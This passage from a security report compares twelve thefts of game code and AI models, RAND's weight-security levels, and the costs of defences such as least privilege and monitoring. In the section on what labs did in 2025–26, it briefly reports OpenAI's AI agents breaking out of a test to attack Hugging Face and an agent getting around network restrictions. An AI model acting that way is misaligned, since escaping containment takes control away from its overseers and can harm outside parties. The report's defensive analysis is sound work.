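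A conviction can punish the thief and may discourage others, but it comes slowly and doesn't recover what was stolen. Gembe's trial came about three years after his break-in, and Linwei Ding was convicted more than three and a half years after he began copying Google's files. A lead of four months, or even eight, would have ended long before either verdict, and a stolen model would probably be out of date by the time of the trial.

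The threat of prison should work best on people who have careers to lose and live where the courts can reach them. That describes most of a lab's employees and contractors, who also have the easiest access. The threat did not deter Kurtaj, who was already facing charges. It would hardly deter a foreign officer who never leaves his country, though the risk of sanctions or similar theft in return might deter his government.

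A company can also make a theft matter less. Valve did this by finishing *Half-Life 2*, which left few people with a reason to play the leaked version. A lab can train a better model, which makes the stolen one less useful to a competitor but does little to protect people whose computers it can still break into. To protect them, the lab would have to help them fix their systems before the thief uses the model. AISI makes a similar point about open models, which lag behind closed ones and so give defenders time to prepare while only the closed models have the newest abilities.

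After a theft, defenders would have less time to prepare, perhaps none if the thief could run the model immediately. The lab could still use its own copy to search widely used software for flaws and report them to the software's makers. It would probably have to tell many companies why the matter was urgent, and the theft would then be hard to keep out of the press.

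## Which weaknesses recur and what would have stopped them

The same five weaknesses recur in the known cases, which gives some idea of what it would have taken to prevent the thefts. They are login credentials that someone can steal or trick the owner into giving up, accounts with more access than their holders need for their work, chats and documents that reveal secrets or lead to other systems, outside firms or software with insiders' access rights, and copying or use that nobody notices.

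In the table, "shown" means there is public evidence of the weakness, "absent" means the public account is evidence against it, and "unknown" means outsiders can't tell. The table leaves out the recorder at OpenAI, because no court has ruled on it, and CyberLeek's leaks, because nobody has explained how CyberLeek got the game.

| Case | Login proof stolen or talked out of someone | Account with too much reach | Chat or documents gave secrets away or led further | Outsiders with insiders' rights | Copying or use that nobody noticed |
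|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve, 2003 | Shown | Shown | Shown | Unknown | Shown |
| Nvidia, 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft, 2022 | Unknown | Shown | Unknown | Unknown | Absent |
| Okta, 2022 | Absent | Shown | Absent | Shown | Absent |
| Rockstar, 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Shown |
| Google, 2022–23 | Absent | Unknown | Absent | Absent | Shown |
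| OpenAI, 2023 | Unknown | Shown | Shown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Shown | Shown |
| Mistral, 2024 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Shown | Shown |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Absent | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| OpenAI (Hacktron), 2026 | Shown | Shown | Unknown | Shown | Unknown |
| Anthropic (Cathedral), 2026 | Unknown | Shown | Shown | Shown | Absent |

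The most common weakness is an account with too much access, found in seven of the nine cases where outsiders can tell. Intruders are certain to have stolen credentials, or tricked someone into giving them up, in only two cases. That is surprisingly few for a weakness companies hear so much about, but the main reason is that victims rarely explain how an intruder got in. A third of the table's cells are unknown, including Nvidia's whole row.

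Some of the marks are debatable. Okta's support engineers could see only a little more than they needed. Valve's row depends heavily on Axel Gembe's account, and the Mythos row on one unnamed source. "Absent" in the last column means that the company noticed something. Microsoft noticed too late to protect 37 GB of code, and Anthropic noticed only some of what Cathedral did.

### Five defences, case by case

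Hardware keys and other phishing-resistant logins might have stopped the thefts at Nvidia, Microsoft and Rockstar, but only if the intruders got in with a bought password or by deceiving somebody. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists Rockstar among its examples of social engineering, but says only that the Uber attacker "allegedly" used a similar approach at Rockstar. Ordinary MFA would have been a weaker obstacle, since RAND cites a criminal service, sold for about $400 a month, that gets past it. At Valve, a hardware key would probably have slowed Gembe down, because cracked passwords alone would not have been enough.

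Keys would have made no difference at Okta or against Hacktron, because the intruders took over sessions that employees had already opened. They would not have helped at Google, Meta or Mistral, or in the Mythos case, because the person responsible already had legitimate access.

Limiting access by project would have stopped the Mythos group if the contractor's login had worked only for the models under contract. The outsider at OpenAI in 2023 would have needed the account of somebody who worked on GPT-4, not just any employee's. At Valve and Microsoft, and in Hacktron's case, the intruder would still have got in but found much less. The limit would have done little to stop Linwei Ding, whose job required many of the files he took, and nothing to stop the people who shared LLaMA and the Mistral model.

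Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this kind of separation, which they call compartmentalisation, as the main way to protect research methods. It can start informally, with teams sharing sensitive results only with colleagues who need them. The next step is a formal list of compartments, each with a codeword, its own confidentiality agreement and a record of who is allowed access. Against most state attackers, they add encryption between compartments, so that even a spy employed by the lab could learn only one part of how it makes its models.

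Keeping sensitive work out of general chat would almost certainly have stopped the 2023 OpenAI theft, since the hacker reached only company-wide Slack channels. It would have left Cathedral with less to read at Anthropic, and might have kept Rockstar's clips from Arion Kurtaj, if they came from Slack. It would have changed little in the other cases, though Gembe would have had less to read in Gabe Newell's email.

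This defence has become harder to maintain because staff now use AI tools that can read large amounts of internal material. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to most of the code might show restricted material to someone who isn't authorised to see it. A lab that moves its most sensitive discussions into a closed channel could undo that separation by connecting an assistant to the channel.

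Narrower access for outsiders would have prevented more of the known AI losses than any other measure. Meta and Mistral could have given partners an endpoint instead of the weights, although an endpoint would not have served researchers who wanted to study LLaMA's weights. A narrower login for the contractor would have kept the Mythos group out. OpenAI restricted what a forum login could do after Hacktron got in, and the same change a month earlier would have closed that route. With narrower access at Anthropic, Cathedral might still have reached sales records, but not Slack messages about advanced models.

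The problem is much older than AI labs. RAND cites the theft of customer data from the American retailer Target, in which attackers broke into a heating and air-conditioning contractor and then used its access to Target's network. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that companies write security requirements into contracts and hold suppliers to standards similar to their own. A contract would at least make someone at the supplier responsible for an account with too much access, though it would not fix the account itself.

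Monitoring can cut a leak short, but it doesn't keep anyone out. An alarm at Ding's first uploads in May 2022 would have protected most of the 500 files. The Mythos group should have been easier to catch, because Anthropic knew which organisations were supposed to have the model, so a request from any other account was a warning sign. Microsoft's code leaked despite monitoring, and neither monitoring nor limits on outbound data would have helped Meta or Mistral once a recipient had a copy.

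RAND also suggests honeypots, which are decoys that no employee has a reason to open. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add "canary traps", which are false details planted to trace a leak to its source. Both can expose an intruder whom ordinary monitoring may miss because they behave exactly like a normal employee.

None of the five would have covered all twelve cases. RAND similarly warns that extra spending on defending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere.

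### RAND's security levels

RAND based its 2024 study on interviews with 32 experts, including staff from AI companies and national security officials. It identified 38 ways to steal model weights and set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 also meets the requirements of SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People, time and budget for one operation | Known intruders who roughly fit |
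|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | None clearly |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Kurtaj; Gembe, except that he took months |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Lapsus$, Ding, the Mythos contractor |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, $10 million | None known |
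| SL5 | The most capable states' top priorities | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | None known |

These groups fit RAND's security levels only loosely. Lapsus$ had about the right number of people for SL3, but some were teenagers, not experienced professionals. However, it offered phone company insiders 20,000 dollars a week, twice the whole SL2 budget. The Mythos group apparently had little technical skill, but RAND puts insiders at SL3 whatever their skill, because they start with access that others have to steal. By the same reasoning, a lab that stops at SL2 has no planned defence against its own staff. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level.

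A lab that achieved SL3 could expect to stop most of the known intruders without exotic equipment. RAND puts least privilege and MFA at SL1, the most basic level, and hardware keys for sensitive actions at SL2. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme, automatic detection of unusual behaviour and a second, independent layer of defence. The victims' most common weakness was a failure of least privilege, which RAND expects even of a company that fears only amateurs.

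SL4 requires four independent layers and SL5 eight, with stored weights on a completely isolated network. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and thought labs would need help from the national security community.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impossible. A few thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The twelve cases can't settle this, because no state is known to have carried out any of the break-ins.

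The 2024 levels, however, apply only to weights. Of the twelve losses, only LLaMA and the Mistral model involved weights, and in both cases the company had handed them over. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly filled the gap with five matching levels for research methods. They listed 44 ways of stealing a method, including watching a screen over someone's shoulder, getting a researcher to talk and learning from former employees. Their experts rated some routes, such as exposed passwords, as feasible even for amateurs.

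Neither study sets levels for use of the running model. In 2024, RAND explicitly excluded misuse of legitimate endpoints, although its levels include some query limits meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model from its answers. The Mythos case therefore falls largely outside both frameworks, even though it is the best-known loss of an unreleased model.

In May 2026 Thiergart and colleagues published a first version of a detailed data-centre standard for SL5, the top level. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, has since called in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for a national effort to reach that level. Some labs may have had more basic work to do. In *Security*, an undated talk about protecting weights, one of the people behind the SL5 standard said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which would fail SL2 because it allows weights only on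 servers.

### What the labs did in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI already had a substantial security programme when Hacktron got into its monorepo in July 2026. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reported that the company had funded 28 outside research projects on cybersecurity from more than a thousand applications. According to SecurityWeek, the company had also hired the startup SpecterOps to attack its corporate, cloud and production systems continuously. Testers can't try everything, and Hacktron's route went through a forum that probably looked unimportant.

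That same month, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. In August, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to an anonymous source in a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes an internal "code red" that put more than 250 people to work on hundreds of systems. The company then turned the effort into a permanent process in which each reported flaw gets an owner and someone retests the fix after it goes live.

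Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) lists measures that address the weaknesses in the table more directly. OpenAI uses AI models to search its systems for excessive permissions and unintended connections, both of which Hacktron's route depended on. AI also sorts almost all security alerts before a person sees them, which helps only if the sorting is good.

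In early November, after Reuters asked about employees' complaints, OpenAI announced another security sprint. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* quotes the announcement, which raised the top reward for reporting a flaw to $172,000. Hacktron had received $6,500. OpenAI also said that Cathedral, which had recently broken into Anthropic, would help test its defences. That seems sensible, though it gives one more outside firm a close look at a lab's systems.

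Later that month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had restructured its research systems and now monitored every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. OpenAI designed these controls mainly to contain its own models, but the monitoring might also catch an intruder who uses an employee's agent to search files. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the same post, notes that employees can still connect internal models to Slack, code and company infrastructure. OpenAI monitors those connections for data leaving the company.

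Anthropic's controls on its weights, including the caps on outbound data it introduced in May 2025, are meant to stop roughly the attackers described in RAND's SL3. They do little to protect meeting transcripts or chat, which Cathedral reached in October 2026.

Announcements like these show what a company has started, but outsiders have a much harder time telling what it has finished. A fall in the number of employees who can read OpenAI's monorepo or query an unreleased model would be better evidence of progress than another sprint.

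### What restrictions cost

OpenAI admits that its new requirements slow model releases. After an agent got around its network restrictions in September 2026, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. It also took engineers off their previous work to work on security.

Competition makes such drawbacks hard to accept. Frenkel and colleagues reported that, months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, later wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The company has since held back a finished model, so his claim is too absolute, but it describes the pressure well.

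Security disrupts work much more when it has to stop more capable attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect very little disruption at the first two of their levels and noticeable disruption at their counterpart to SL3. A lab defending against leading states would have to restrict foreign travel, review staff's social media posts and search people as they leave secure rooms. The top level may require living quarters on site. It also bars anyone from working in more than one of the most secret compartments, which is a serious handicap in a field where a good idea often comes from combining two others. The experts consulted mostly agreed that strong security was necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether protecting a particular secret was worth the expense.

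Less open debate also harms safety. The employees who warned OpenAI about its security knew what was wrong partly because they could see beyond their own projects. In a strictly divided lab, fewer people could spot a dangerous decision by another team, and those who did would have fewer colleagues to ask about it. Whistleblower protection, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend from the second level up, only helps people who can see the problem.

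Contreras reports in *Rockstar Games Breaks Silence on Infamous 2022 GTA VI Leak* that the studio rolled back home working for nearly everyone after the theft and phased in five days a week at the office during 2024, citing security. Jennifer Kolbe, a Rockstar director, said the security team would not love having "the game in that many environments". For AI research methods, a ban on remote work appears only at the top security level, where the attackers are the most capable states. By that standard, Rockstar was stricter than most AI labs need to be, though it was protecting an exceptionally sought-after game.

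The ban did not prevent the leaks of August 2026, but it may have prevented others. Nobody has shown that CyberLeek's copy came from Rockstar's offices rather than from an outside firm. When staff work in the office, a studio can more easily reject logins from anywhere else. That could have stopped someone in a hotel room with a Fire Stick, unless he had first taken over an office computer. But a studio could get much of the same benefit by letting staff work from home only on company computers, which would be far less of a burden on them.

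The least disruptive defences for an AI lab are probably the ones that affect outsiders. Limiting a contractor to the models under contract, or raising an alarm when an unlisted account queries a restricted model, would hardly slow researchers down. Splitting up a monorepo or closing most chat channels would affect everyone every day. A lab short of time should start with the measures that affect outsiders, which it has no good excuse to skip.

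### Why twelve cases give no rates

The table includes only thefts that came to light, often because a thief boasted or a security firm wanted publicity. Such thieves and firms also give detailed accounts. Gembe explained how he got into Valve, Hacktron and Cathedral described their own work, and a member of the Mythos group talked to Bloomberg. Those four rows contain 14 of the table's 25 "shown" marks. Nvidia said little and its row is blank, but its defences were not necessarily any better.

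This report's cases don't include thefts that stayed secret. RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The Cyber Safety Review Board also complained of companies' "chronic underreporting" of ordinary attacks. Most of the AI cases involve OpenAI and Anthropic, and other labs may have had fewer break-ins or said less about them.

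The table also omits failed attempts, so it cannot show how much any weakness raises the risk of a theft. Accounts with too much access appear in seven of nine cases, or 78 per cent. If 80 per cent of all companies gave their staff such accounts, we would expect about the same share even if the weakness had no effect on which companies were robbed. Measuring the effect would require knowing how common the weakness is among companies that attackers tried and failed to rob, and no such count exists. The case for least privilege rests on what intruders visibly did with the access they found, which is good evidence about the size of a loss but not about its likelihood.

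A defence is also easy to overrate if it is judged only by whether it would have stopped the theft that happened. Lapsus$ bought passwords, hijacked phone numbers and bribed employees, so a group that failed against a hardware key would probably have tried something else. Kurtaj attacked three companies from one hotel room. Some intruders would have given up or chosen an easier target, but an easier target is no use to someone who badly wants one particular unreleased model.
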